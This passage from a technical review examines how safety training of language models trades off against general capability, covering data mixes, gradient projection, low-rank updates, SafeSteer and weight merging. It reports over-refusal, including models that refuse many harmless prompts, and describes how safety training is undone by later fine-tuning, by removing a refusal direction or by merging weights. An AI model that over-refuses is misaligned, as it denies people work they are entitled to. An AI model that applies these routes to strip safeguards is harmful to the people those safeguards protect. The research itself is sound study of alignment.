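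Qwen's maths score fell by about 10 points with or without general data, while its MMLU and coding scores hardly changed. The drop could be a real loss of ability, or the model may have learned to write answers too short for problems with many steps. The 12,000 OpenOrca examples may also have contributed, but the comparison includes no model trained on OpenOrca alone. Llama's 9-point gain on MMLU after mixed training is also questionable. Bach and colleagues measured 68.0 for the same original model, so general data may only have taught Llama to answer in the format that Mou and colleagues' test expected.

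### A change of proportion by accident

A developer can change the proportion of safety data without meaning to. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) did this in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* while training a Brazilian Portuguese model with 1.7 billion parameters. To make the model safer, they increased the number of harmful seed prompts from 50 to 465 and generated 1,539 refusal examples from them, but kept only 200 general examples, as before. The share of general examples fell from about 49 percent to 10.6 percent, and the model refused 17 of 34 harmless test prompts, nearly double the earlier rate.

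They then kept all 1,539 refusals and raised the number of general examples to 1,700. Over-refusal fell from half of the 34 harmless prompts to 8, and then to 4 after they also added more examples of helping people in a crisis.

Menezes and colleagues then trained six models, keeping the refusal and helpfulness examples fixed and varying the share of general data in the mix from 10 to 60 percent. Over-refusal fell from 11 of 34 prompts at 10 percent to 2 at 50 percent, then rose to 4 at 60 percent. The models refused all 16 harmful test prompts at general shares up to 30 percent, and 14 or 15 at higher shares. The researchers recommend a share of about 40 percent, but they trained only one model at each share, and results at neighbouring shares often differ by only one or two prompts, so the evidence for the large fall in over-refusal is stronger than the evidence for an exact best share.

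The released model shows little sign of having lost ability. Its average score on four classification tasks was 45.0 before safety training and 45.1 after. It scored close to chance on three multiple-choice exams both before and after, so those exams could hardly have detected a loss. Its score for following precise formatting instructions fell from 27.8 to 22.2 percent, but these percentages are consistent with a test of 36 prompts, in which case the drop amounts to two prompts.

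### Proportion and durability

If general data makes safety training less restrictive, it may also make that training easier to undo. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, using the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model on 1,000 safety examples mixed with 9,000, 4,000, 1,000 or 250 harmless instructions, so safety data made up 10, 20, 50 or 80 percent of the mix. They then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Before and after this fine-tuning, another language model scored the answers to harmful prompts from 1 (safest) to 5.

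A higher share of safety data made the models safer both immediately and after further fine-tuning, with a larger improvement after further fine-tuning. At very high shares, immediate safety stopped improving meaningfully and utility fell noticeably. Every model had the same 1,000 safety examples, so the added durability can't come from more safety data.

Some of the difference may come from where the models started. In the main experiment, which used a 10 percent share, Mistral's harmfulness score rose from 1.39 just after safety training to 3.67 after fine-tuning on 10,000 more harmless examples, and Qwen's rose from 2.05 to 3.24. Mistral in particular was already close to the safest possible score before the further fine-tuning, so it had far more room to improve afterwards. Baseline durability was also poor. The share of harmful answers rose from 10.5 to 70.1 percent in Mistral and from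 28.8 to 58.7 percent in Qwen, even though none of the additional data was meant as an attack.

The measure of utility in the scan is ROUGE-L, which counts how much of a reference answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. If $\mathrm{LCS}(r,a)$ is the length of the longest sequence of words that the reference $r$ and the answer $a$ share in order, possibly with gaps, then

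$$P=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(r,a)}{|a|},\qquad R=\frac{\mathrm{LCS}(r,a)}{|r|},\qquad \text{ROUGE-L}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If the reference answer is "Paris is the capital of France", the wrong answer "Lyon is the capital of France" gets a ROUGE-L score of 0.83, while the correct answer "France's capital city is Paris" scores less than 0.2. A fall in ROUGE-L may therefore reflect refusals, a change in style or a loss of ability.

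The model with an 80 percent safety share was also trained on only 250 ordinary instructions, which may have made its answers less like the reference answers. This can't easily explain the whole difference, since utility was still lower after the Alpaca fine-tuning, which should have supplied much of the missing training. The scan is good evidence that the safety share affects durability, at least against harmless fine-tuning, but much weaker evidence that durability reduces general capability.

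### Better examples at the same volume

Durability also depends on what the safe answers contain. In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared stock refusals with answers that explain why the request is harmful and suggest something else. Each training set had 1,000 safety examples and 9,000 harmless ones. After further training on harmless data, Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers to 79.8 percent of harmful prompts if it had learned stock refusals and 60.6 percent if it had learned explanations. The two resulting models refused similar shares of harmless prompts, 9.2 and 9.6 percent, and had similar ROUGE-L scores.

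The explanations, which were the more durable answers, also seemed to require a smaller change to the model than a stock refusal. On a batch of four harmful prompts, the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training would make) had a norm of 7.3 for the explanations and 58.6 for the refusal. The model already assigned the explanations a fairly high probability, so training had less to change. This is one small measurement, restricted to the model's output layer, but it is consistent with the earlier finding that the size of a change doesn't reliably predict its effects.

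Training for token depth didn't help in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested Qi and colleagues' method of teaching a model to recover from a harmful opening, using three base models and three kinds of safe answer. After the further harmless training, the version trained with recovery examples gave more harmful answers than the version without them in eight of the nine comparisons.

Fine-tuning with some safety data can leave a model less safe than fine-tuning with none. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on seven tasks, including maths, translation and medical questions, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. Without safety data, the average attack success rate for Llama-3-8B-Instruct was 20.2 percent. Adding random examples from the BeaverTails dataset raised it to 59.2 percent, while adding random examples from the Aegis dataset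 lowered it to 7.5 percent.

The DataRx method chooses examples that would teach the model something it doesn't already do. The researchers first average the model's hidden states over 100 refusals and over 100 harmful answers, which gives a refusal centre $C_r^l$ and a compliance centre $C_c^l$ at each layer $l$. A prompt and response $d$, with hidden state $h^l(d)$, then gets the score

$$s^l(d)=\cos\big(h^l(d),C_r^l\big)-\cos\big(h^l(d),C_c^l\big)$$

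They compute this for both the safe answer in the dataset and the answer the model would give, average over the layers, and keep the examples with the largest gap. With examples chosen this way from BeaverTails, Llama's attack success rate was 13.7 percent. The method draws only on harmful requests with refusals, so it also excludes many of the bad examples that random sampling would include.

Accuracy on the seven tasks mostly changed by less than 2 percent, which suggests that the added safety data did little harm to the skill each model was learning. Those accuracies don't measure unrelated abilities. When the researchers varied the share of safety data in the maths training, safer models generally refused more harmless prompts. More BeaverTails data made the models less safe, so a higher proportion of safety data doesn't guarantee a safer model.

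The balance within the safety data also affects how often a model gives unsafe answers and refuses harmless requests, though neither rate measures its ability. Li and colleagues trained the same Llama model on three different sets of 2,400 examples. With safety examples alone, it gave unsafe answers 2.1 percent of the time and refused 56.5 percent of harmless requests. With only harmless prompts that look harmful, it gave unsafe answers 27.4 percent of the time and refused 18.1 percent of harmless requests. Compared with safety examples alone, an equal mix of the two cut refusals of harmless requests by about half, to 27.7 percent, and raised unsafe answers by about two points, to 4.4 percent.

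### Unequal cost across languages

Safety data also has a mix of languages, and a model can become less useful in one language than in another. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) measured this by comparing four models, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, to versions whose refusal mechanism they had disabled by removing a single direction from the weights. Both versions of each model answered harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The researchers defined the safety cost as the share of comparisons in which another language model judged the disabled version's answer more helpful.

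Models lost more general capability in most of the other languages than in English, and in many of them safety training also gave less protection from harmful answers. In Chinese, safety improved nearly as much as in English, but most of the models lost more capability. Qwen3-32B lost little capability in some languages, but only because its safety training barely worked in them. Yoon and colleagues didn't vary the training data, so we can't tell from their results whether adding safety examples in those languages would help. One hint is that Llama-3.3's safety improved slightly more in Thai, the only one of the five non-English languages it officially supports, than in English, though it also lost slightly more capability in Thai.

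On the hardest of the three prompt sets, differences in refusal explained most of the differences in loss between languages. On the other two, refusal rates were often nearly the same, but the loss still differed. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred the answer with more practical detail or broader coverage. Over-refusal therefore doesn't explain all of the loss, but the loss needn't be one of ability. The disabled version could give the fuller answer after only one direction was removed from its weights, so the model must have kept the knowledge behind that answer through safety training.

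## Holding the model near its starting point: KL penalties, gradient projection and low-rank updates

A developer can also reduce the capability lost to safety training without changing the data mix, by limiting how the training changes the model. Some methods limit how far the model's answers can shift, and others limit the directions in which its weights can move. With these methods, scores on general tests often fall by less than one point. But the limits also restrict the safety training, so a small drop may only mean that the model changed little.

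### A penalty for moving away

Many developers who use reinforcement learning add a KL penalty to the reward. The training then maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training (the reference model), $r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

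If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer would be its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 2 percent of the time, and the reward $r$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else. The trained model would refuse 99.8 percent of the time with $\beta=0.1$, 53 percent with $\beta=0.25$ and only 5 percent with $\beta=1$. Raising $\beta$ should protect general capability, because a larger KL divergence tends to come with more forgetting, but it also preserves more of the unsafe answers.

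The conflict arises because the penalty applies to the training prompts, which in safety training are largely harmful requests, where the model's behaviour most needs to change. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) compares models trained on safety data with and without the penalty. Without it, the models became much safer but lost a good deal of general capability. Adding the penalty preserved more capability but left the models much less safe than those trained without it. The experiment only switched the penalty on and off, so it doesn't show how the trade-off changes with $\beta$. The paper also gives $\beta$ as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. In the example above, 0.001 would hardly restrain the model at all.

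### Projecting the safety gradient

Niu and colleagues replace the penalty with a restriction on the direction of each update, a method they call null-space constrained policy optimisation (NSPO). It relies on the fact that a language model consists largely of weight matrices, each of which multiplies the hidden states that reach it. For each weight matrix $W$, the method works as follows:

1. Feed the original model 1,000 general examples, drawn from common-sense instructions, maths and code. Record the inputs that reach $W$, one for each token, as the columns of a matrix $K$.
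2. Find the directions that these inputs hardly use. These are the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$ with eigenvalues close to zero (below 0.0005 in the experiments). They span an approximate null space, and they form the columns of a matrix $\hat U$.
3. Compute the safety gradient $G$ as usual, then keep only the part that lies in the null space:

$$\tilde G=GP,\qquad P=\hat U\hat U^{\top}$$

4. Update the weights with the projected gradient, $W_{\mathrm{new}}=W-\eta\tilde G$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

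Because $PK\approx 0$, the updated matrix gives nearly the same outputs as the original on the general examples ($W_{\mathrm{new}}K\approx WK$), whatever the safety training does elsewhere.

For a two-dimensional example, take a layer with two inputs, one output and the weights $W=(1,2)$. A general prompt produces the input $k=(2,1)$, so the output is 4. A harmful prompt produces the input $s=(1,3)$, so the output is 7, and the aim of safety training is to lower it. The gradient of that output with respect to the weights is $G=(1,3)$. The projection that removes the direction of $k$ is

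$$P=I-\frac{kk^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}=\begin{pmatrix}0.2&-0.4\\-0.4&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad GP=(-1,\,2)$$

With a step size of 0.1, the results are:

| | Weights | Output on general prompt | Output on harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 |
| Ordinary step | (0.9, 1.7) | 3.5 | 6 |
| Projected step | (1.1, 1.8) | 4 | 6.5 |

The projected step leaves the general output unchanged but makes only half as much progress on safety. If the harmful input had been (4, 2), which points in the same direction as the general one, the projection would have removed the whole gradient and the layer would have learned nothing. Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never makes the safety objective worse, but their proof allows for steps that don't improve it either. Progress on safety therefore depends on how much real harmful and general inputs overlap, which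 is also central to geometric theories of the trade-off.

The size of the null space plays much the same role as $\beta$. Using more general examples or a lower eigenvalue threshold shrinks the null space, which should protect capability but limit safety gains. In the researchers' detailed results for Qwen, though, the threshold made little difference. Lowering it from 0.05 to 0.0005 raised the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 21.1 to 23.0 percent and changed MMLU by less than 0.1 points.

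For the main experiment, they trained two models on 11,000 safety examples. The only general data they used was the 1,000 examples used to compute the projection. The table gives scores before and after training.

| Test | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack success rate (%)** | | |
| AdvBench | 1.4 → 0.1 | 1.3 → 0.3 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 3.3 → 2.2 | 3.0 → 0.5 |
| HarmBench | 7.5 → 0.2 | 13.8 → 0.5 |
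| JailbreakBench | 2.0 → 1.3 | 3.0 → 0.7 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.2 → 16.8 | 41.9 → 19.5 |
| HarmfulQA | 1.9 → 0.1 | 3.3 → 0.1 |
| ALERT | 3.8 → 1.0 | 8.6 → 0.8 |
| **General capability (%)** | | |
| MMLU | 63.8 → 63.6 | 71.7 → 71.7 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate knowledge) | 23.2 → 22.5 | 27.7 → 27.7 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 96.2 → 93.2 | 94.4 → 94.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 75.4 → 76.4 | 81.7 → 82.0 |
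| MATH (competition maths) | 27.6 → 27.1 | 74.8 → 75.1 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.7 → 5.0 | 37.8 → 39.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 13.4 → 13.4 | 24.1 → 24.1 |

Qwen lost almost nothing. The largest drop was Llama's 2.9 points on AlpacaEval, the only one of the seven general tests that uses open-ended requests, so new refusals may explain part of it. Llama's loss on OlympiadBench was small in points but amounted to about an eighth of its score. NSPO wasn't the safest method on every test. On SORRY-Bench, for example, the competing method W-DOOR brought Qwen down to 15.0 percent, but it also cut Qwen's GSM8K score from 81.7 to 57.9.

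Li, An and colleagues (2026) had less success with the method in *SafeSteer*, where they reran it on four models as a baseline for their own. They generated responses by always taking the most probable next token.

| Model | Average attack success (%) | Average general score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9 → 1.2 | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6 → 4.7 | 68.9 → 68.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3 → 5.4 | 63.6 → 63.2 |
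| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 → 3.8 | 63.6 → 63.1 |

In three of the four models, general capability fell very little, but safety also barely changed. Researchers have little incentive to tune a rival method, so the rerun may have used poor settings. It also used a different judge of harmfulness for most tests. Even so, someone who looked only at the general scores would think the method had worked very well.

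### Protecting two directions instead of thousands

Sun and colleagues also project the safety gradient, but they choose the protected directions differently. NSPO protects a layer's outputs on general inputs. Orthogonal gradient projection (February 2026) protects the model's loss on general data. For each of a few reference datasets, the researchers compute the gradient of that loss. They turn these gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of $U$, and subtract the part of the safety gradient $g$ that lies along them:

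$$\tilde g=g-UU^{\top}g$$

The main experiments use only two reference directions, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, each from about 200 examples. Blocking two directions in a model with billions of weights restricts safety training far less than NSPO does, but the protection is also weaker. A step perpendicular to a gradient leaves the loss unchanged only if the step is very small, and the gradient changes as the weights change. Sun and colleagues therefore recompute the directions every 5 steps in preference tuning and every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

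Recomputing the directions seems necessary. Preference tuning without projection cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, from 3.3 to 1.6 percent. With projection the score was 3.4 percent, but it was only 1.5 percent when the researchers computed the directions just once. The choice of reference data also mattered, since the score recovered only to 1.9 percent with the helpfulness direction alone.

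The results are more mixed after supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning:

| Model | Version | StrongReject (higher is safer) | MMLU | IFEval (following precise instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 44.8 | 73.5 | 64.3 |
| | Ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 72.1 | 51.9 |
| | With projection | 97.1 | 70.6 | 64.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Original | 56.6 | 71.1 | 67.3 |
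| | Ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 69.0 | 43.3 |
| | With projection | 94.5 | 70.0 | 57.7 |

Projection prevented most of the loss in instruction following, although Llama still lost nearly 10 points. It also reduced some of the safety gains. On WildChat, another safety test where higher scores are better, Llama scored 59.4 after ordinary training and 45.8 with projection.

Sun and colleagues summarise their results as an "average gain", which rises from 19.7 to 33.0 percent for Llama when they add projection. The individual scores are a much better guide to capability loss, because this figure is the mean percentage change across ten safety and capability tests. More than half of the 33 percent comes from WildChat. An increase of 1.4 points on SimpleQA counts as a gain of 73 percent, while the loss of nearly 10 points on IFEval counts as only 14 percent.

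### Low-rank updates

Another restriction limits how many directions a weight change can have. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains only two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$:

$$W=W_0+BA,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{m\times r},\quad A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times n}$$

The rank $r$ is small. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank of 8 means training about 66,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The resulting change to the matrix can be large, but it depends on at most eight independent directions of the input.

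Mou and colleagues (October 2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same 4,000 safety examples, without general data.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak success (%) | MMLU | MATH-500 | Conversation (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original model | 40.1 | 70.4 | 71.2 | 7.7 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 67.2 | 60.4 | 6.6 |
| | Low-rank | 7.8 | 69.5 | 70.2 | 7.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original model | 18.3 | 54.5 | 45.8 | 7.4 |
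| | Full fine-tuning | 0.1 | 9.3 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
| | Low-rank | 0.5 | 53.5 | 45.6 | 7.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Original model | 56.7 | 56.8 | 10.0 | 6.6 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.0 | 6.3 | 0.4 | 3.1 |
| | Low-rank | 7.2 | 53.4 | 12.6 | 6.2 |

The best result was on Llama, where low-rank training made the model almost as safe as full fine-tuning did and avoided nearly all of the capability loss. Qwen and Mistral ended up somewhat less safe with low-rank training than with full fine-tuning. The pattern was similar in a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, where MMLU fell from 75.5 to 45.2 after full fine-tuning but only to 73.3 after low-rank training. The learning rate was ten times higher for the low-rank runs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank.

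The low-rank models did better even though their weights moved more than in full fine-tuning in most layers. Their hidden states shifted less on harmless prompts and more on jailbreak prompts. Mou and colleagues think this is because the low-rank safety update acts on different input directions from the original weights. To test this, they compared the eight most important input directions of the original matrix, $V_0$, with those of the update, $V_\Delta$. The largest entry in $V_\Delta^{\top}V_0$ was typically below 0.1 for low-rank training and generally above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

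The low figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because two random sets of eight directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions would usually also overlap by less than 0.1. The comparison also leaves out the thousands of less important directions in the original matrix, which may matter for capability too. The smaller shift on harmless prompts is better evidence that the update interferes less with ordinary use.

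Low-rank updates don't guarantee a small loss of capability. Sun and colleagues used LoRA as a baseline and found it often did more damage than full fine-tuning. After supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, the low-rank version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 64.8 on MMLU and 29.4 on IFEval, compared with 72.1 and 51.9 for the fully fine-tuned version. The low-rank version also had a perfect score on StrongReject, so the training may have pushed it further towards refusing. How long and how hard a developer trains probably matters as much as the rank.

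### Training on fifty tokens

SafeSteer, from June 2026, restricts which words the training can act on. Li and colleagues first compare a model's hidden states on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions to find a direction associated with refusal. Adding this direction to the hidden states at one layer produces a "teacher" that refuses almost everything, including 95 to 100 percent of harmless requests. (One teacher declined to say who Larry Page is.)

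They then look for the tokens that the teacher favours much more than the original model does. At each of the first five to seven positions in the teacher's refusals, the 200 tokens whose probability has risen by the largest factor get one vote each. The 50 tokens with the most votes form the set $S$, which includes words such as "Sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". Finally, a copy of the original model, the student, writes answers to 100 harmful prompts and learns to match the teacher on those tokens only. At each position, the loss is

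$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{v\in S}p_s(v)\log\frac{p_s(v)}{p_t(v)}$$

where $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. A KL penalty keeps a model close to its old self, whereas this loss moves it towards a model that refuses, but only on 50 tokens out of the whole vocabulary.

When the models always output the most probable token, average attack success fell from 4.6 to 1.5 percent in Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.9 to 0.9 percent in Qwen3-4B. It fell less in the Llama models, from 5.3 to 4.1 percent in the 3-billion-parameter version and from 3.8 to 3.5 percent in the 8-billion-parameter version. No model's average general score fell by more than 0.8 points. When the models instead sampled each token according to its probability, the smaller Llama's average general score fell by 4.5 points, and its score on competition maths fell from 35.4 to 23.8.

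Training on the whole vocabulary instead of 50 tokens lowered the smaller Llama's average on maths and coding from 44.9 to 41.1. This supports the idea that restricting training to 50 tokens protects capability.

Li and colleagues also compared hidden states on 300 general prompts. They took the last layer's state at the final token and reduced it to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation. The student's points almost coincided with the original model's, while the teacher's formed a separate cluster. The teacher differs so much that it may largely determine which two directions the plot shows, which would hide smaller changes in the student. Even if the states really are almost the same, that explains why the student kept its general ability, but not whether anything deep has changed in how it handles harmful requests.

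### What happens when someone else trains the model

Niu and colleagues report no test in which someone fine-tunes the model after its safety training, and the main results for orthogonal gradient projection, low-rank training and SafeSteer don't include one either. In the closest tests, Sun and colleagues used an attack that searches for text to add to a harmful prompt, and Mou and colleagues trained models in three successive rounds, each of which added more safety data. Projection lowered the success rate of Sun and colleagues' attack from 54 to 24 percent after preference tuning. These results show that a model can learn to refuse more often with little loss of general capability, but they don't show that a deeper change would also cause little loss.

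Some of the changes may still be deep in the representational sense. Besides the larger shifts that Mou and colleagues found on jailbreak prompts, Niu and colleagues report that NSPO moved hidden states further on harmful prompts than training with a KL penalty did. Niu and colleagues based this on t-SNE plots, which are designed to show which points are neighbours and can distort the distances between them. Neither result shows how much training it would take to reverse the change.

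NSPO's safety training may survive harmless fine-tuning fairly well. A weight matrix's gradient on an example lies along the inputs the matrix receives from that example. If a customer's data produces inputs like those in $K$, the gradient has almost no component in the null space, so fine-tuning barely changes the safety update. The model could still become less safe, because harmful prompts also produce inputs along some of the directions that fine-tuning changes.

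An attacker would fine-tune on harmful prompts, and nothing would confine the updates to the null space. In the two-dimensional example, the projected step lowered the harmful output from 7 to 6.5. An attacker who trains on the same harmful input can bring it back to 7 with a step size of 0.05, half of what the defender used. The ordinary step lowered the output to 6, so the attacker would need the full 0.1 to reverse it. The projection preserved capability partly by changing less, which also left less for the attacker to undo. Real models have many layers and may behave differently, but the experiment would be easy to run on them.

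A failed version of SafeSteer suggests how little training an attacker might need to make a model less safe. When Li and colleagues used the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct instead of the teacher to help choose the 50 tokens, they got mostly line breaks and other formatting. They then trained the model on the usual 100 prompts in batches of four, which unintentionally raised its attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 1 to 75 percent.

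## Averaging the weights of safer and more capable models

If a model loses capability during alignment training, its developer can recover some of it without further training by averaging the model's weights with its weights from before alignment. The averaged model sometimes scores higher than either of the two models. But averaging partly undoes the alignment training, and giving even a small share of the average to the earlier weights can remove much of the safety gain.

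### Going part of the way back

Let $\theta_0$ be the weights before alignment training and $\theta_1$ the weights after it. Linear interpolation gives each weight a value between the two:

$$\theta(\alpha)=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is the original model, and with $\alpha=1$ it is the aligned one. In the two-input layer from the gradient projection example, an ordinary safety step changed the weights from (1, 2) to (0.9, 1.7):

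| $\alpha$ | Weights | Output on general prompt | Output on harmful prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 4 | 7 |
| 0.5 | (0.95, 1.85) | 3.75 | 6.5 |
| 1 | (0.9, 1.7) | 3.5 | 6 |

Suppose the ideal outputs are 4 on the general prompt and 6 on the harmful one, and the loss is the squared distance from the ideal. Safety training raises the general loss from 0 to 0.25 and lowers the harmful loss from 1 to 0. Averaging the weights from before and after safety training gives a general loss of 0.0625 and a harmful loss of 0.25, so the averaged model recovers three quarters of the lost capability and keeps three quarters of the safety gain.

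Safety tests often count refusals, though, and a model either refuses or it doesn't. If the layer triggered a refusal only when its output was below 6.2, the halfway model would have lost all its safety.

### Why a shared history matters

Averaging the weights of two networks usually fails if they were trained separately, even when they compute the same function. For example, one network might have two hidden units, where the first copies input $a$, the second copies input $b$, and the output is the first minus the second, or $a-b$. A second network has the units in the opposite order and reverses the signs of the output weights, so it also computes $a-b$. In the average of the two, both hidden units equal $(a+b)/2$ and both output weights are zero, so the network always outputs 0.

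Two models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model mostly avoid this problem, because each hidden unit keeps roughly the role it had after pretraining. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, call this shared starting point the most important condition for successful averaging. They also give a bound on how badly an equal average can do:

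$$\mathcal{L}(\theta_{\mathrm{avg}})-\tfrac12\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta_0)+\mathcal{L}(\theta_1)\big)\le\frac{C}{8}\,\|\theta_0-\theta_1\|^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on some task and $C$ limits how sharply that loss can curve. If the two models are twice as far apart, the bound is four times as loose, though averaging them may still work well.

Linear mode connectivity also guarantees less about safety than about general capability. Two models have this property if the loss along the straight line between their weights never rises much above the worse model's loss. Both models are usually decent at general tasks, so a merged model that is not much worse than either is decent too. But the original model is unsafe on harmful requests, and a merged model could meet the condition while being just as unsafe.

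### Recovering what RLHF lost

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, made averaging a standard baseline for other remedies. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, to follow instructions, then ran up to ten rounds of RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness data. In each round, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B on the chosen answers. As the reward rose, scores for reading comprehension and French-to-English translation fell steadily, while common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

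The researchers compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes in the weights, low-rank updates and training the model to imitate its earlier version. All of these reduced the loss of capability but also lowered the reward. At a given level of reward, averaging kept more capability than nearly every alternative, and it also did better than a KL penalty. Mixing pretraining text into RLHF, which had recovered most of the loss for InstructGPT, beat averaging on reading comprehension but not on common sense or translation. Even at four times the volume of the RLHF data, the added text was only about 0.1% of the pretraining data, so it may not have covered many abilities.

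Lin and colleagues then averaged only some of the model's 26 layers. When they averaged the first eight and kept the rest as RLHF had left them, both the reward and the general scores went up. They explain this with a simplified classifier that relies on many weak features, any of which can fail. If two models have learned the same task from $n$ features each, with none in common, averaging them is equivalent to having $2n$ features. Averaging adds nothing if the models depend on the same features or if their tasks have nothing in common. Early layers mostly represent words and other basic properties of text, which chat and translation both need, so by this theory averaging should help most there.

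This led Lin and colleagues to give each third of the model its own ratio. They fixed the average of the three ratios and chose the values that made the merged model most likely to reproduce about 2,000 high-reward answers the RLHF model had generated. On their trade-off curves, this consistently beat using one ratio everywhere. Splitting the model into six or nine parts worked slightly less well than three, probably because the extra ratios overfitted to the reward.

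They also tried the method on two finished 7-billion-parameter chat models:

| Test | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | 8.1 → 9.3 | 11.3 → 11.5 |
| Reading comprehension | 37.5 → 38.9 | 41.2 → 42.5 |
| Common sense | 66.3 → 66.6 | 66.3 → 66.4 |
| Translation | 36.6 → 37.2 | 38.1 → 38.7 |

Every score rose, by at most 1.5 points. The recommended average ratio is 0.2, which by the formula above keeps only a fifth of the change that RLHF made. The reward reportedly stayed intact, which would be surprising with so little of the change kept, so $\alpha$ may be reversed in the recommendation.

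The win rate in the table measures helpfulness, and the reward in the main experiment combines helpfulness with harmlessness, so neither shows how the merged models respond to harmful requests. *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024) merges during RLHF, by combining each gradient with the weight changes from earlier fine-tuning. It reports higher rewards and a smaller loss of capability than averaging the weights after training, but it also aims to improve reward in general.

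### Merged models that beat both originals

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, averaged over a longer stretch of training. They merged pretrained models with the official chat versions, so the two differ by all of the developers' post-training. Most of their merges follow an arc between the two sets of weights, but straight-line averages behaved similarly.

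Besides accuracy, they measured calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its results. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap in each group:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_m\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If a model is 90 percent confident in every answer and gets 40 percent right, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5. Post-training made calibration worse in all seven Gemma and Qwen models compared on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The table shows Gemma-3-12B, where 0 is the pretrained model and 1 is the chat model.

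| Share of chat weights | MMLU-Pro | ECE on MMLU-Pro | MATH (hardest level) | IFEval | ToxiGen (higher is safer) | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 16.3 | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 |
| 0.4 | 44.3 | 0.22 | 38.8 | 40.7 | 43.3 | 58.6 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 48.5 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 55.1 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 55.8 | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 |

At a share of 0.4, the merged model beat both originals on MMLU-Pro, by 4.4 points over the chat model and 1.9 over the pretrained one. But it scored 17 points lower than the chat model on maths and 36 lower on following precise instructions, so few people would want to use it as an assistant. Judged by capability alone, a share of 0.9 was a good compromise. The model kept almost all of its maths and instruction-following ability, gained 1.6 points on MMLU-Pro and was somewhat better calibrated.

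However, the ToxiGen score fell from 86.4 to 58.2. Mixing in one tenth of the pretrained weights removed about two thirds of the gain from post-training on that test. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same merge removed the entire gain. The merged model scored 58.1, compared with 82.8 for the chat model and 60.3 for the pretrained model. Every Qwen merge scored below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, by at most 2.5 points, although Hu and colleagues argue that no merged model is less safe than the pretrained model, which is already public.

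ToxiGen may exaggerate the loss. The pretrained Gemma model and all merges up to a share of 0.5 score 43.2 or 43.3, as expected if they gave the same answer to nearly every question. Part of the sudden change could therefore come from how the models respond to the test's format. A test of harmful requests would have been more informative.

### Merging models or mixing data

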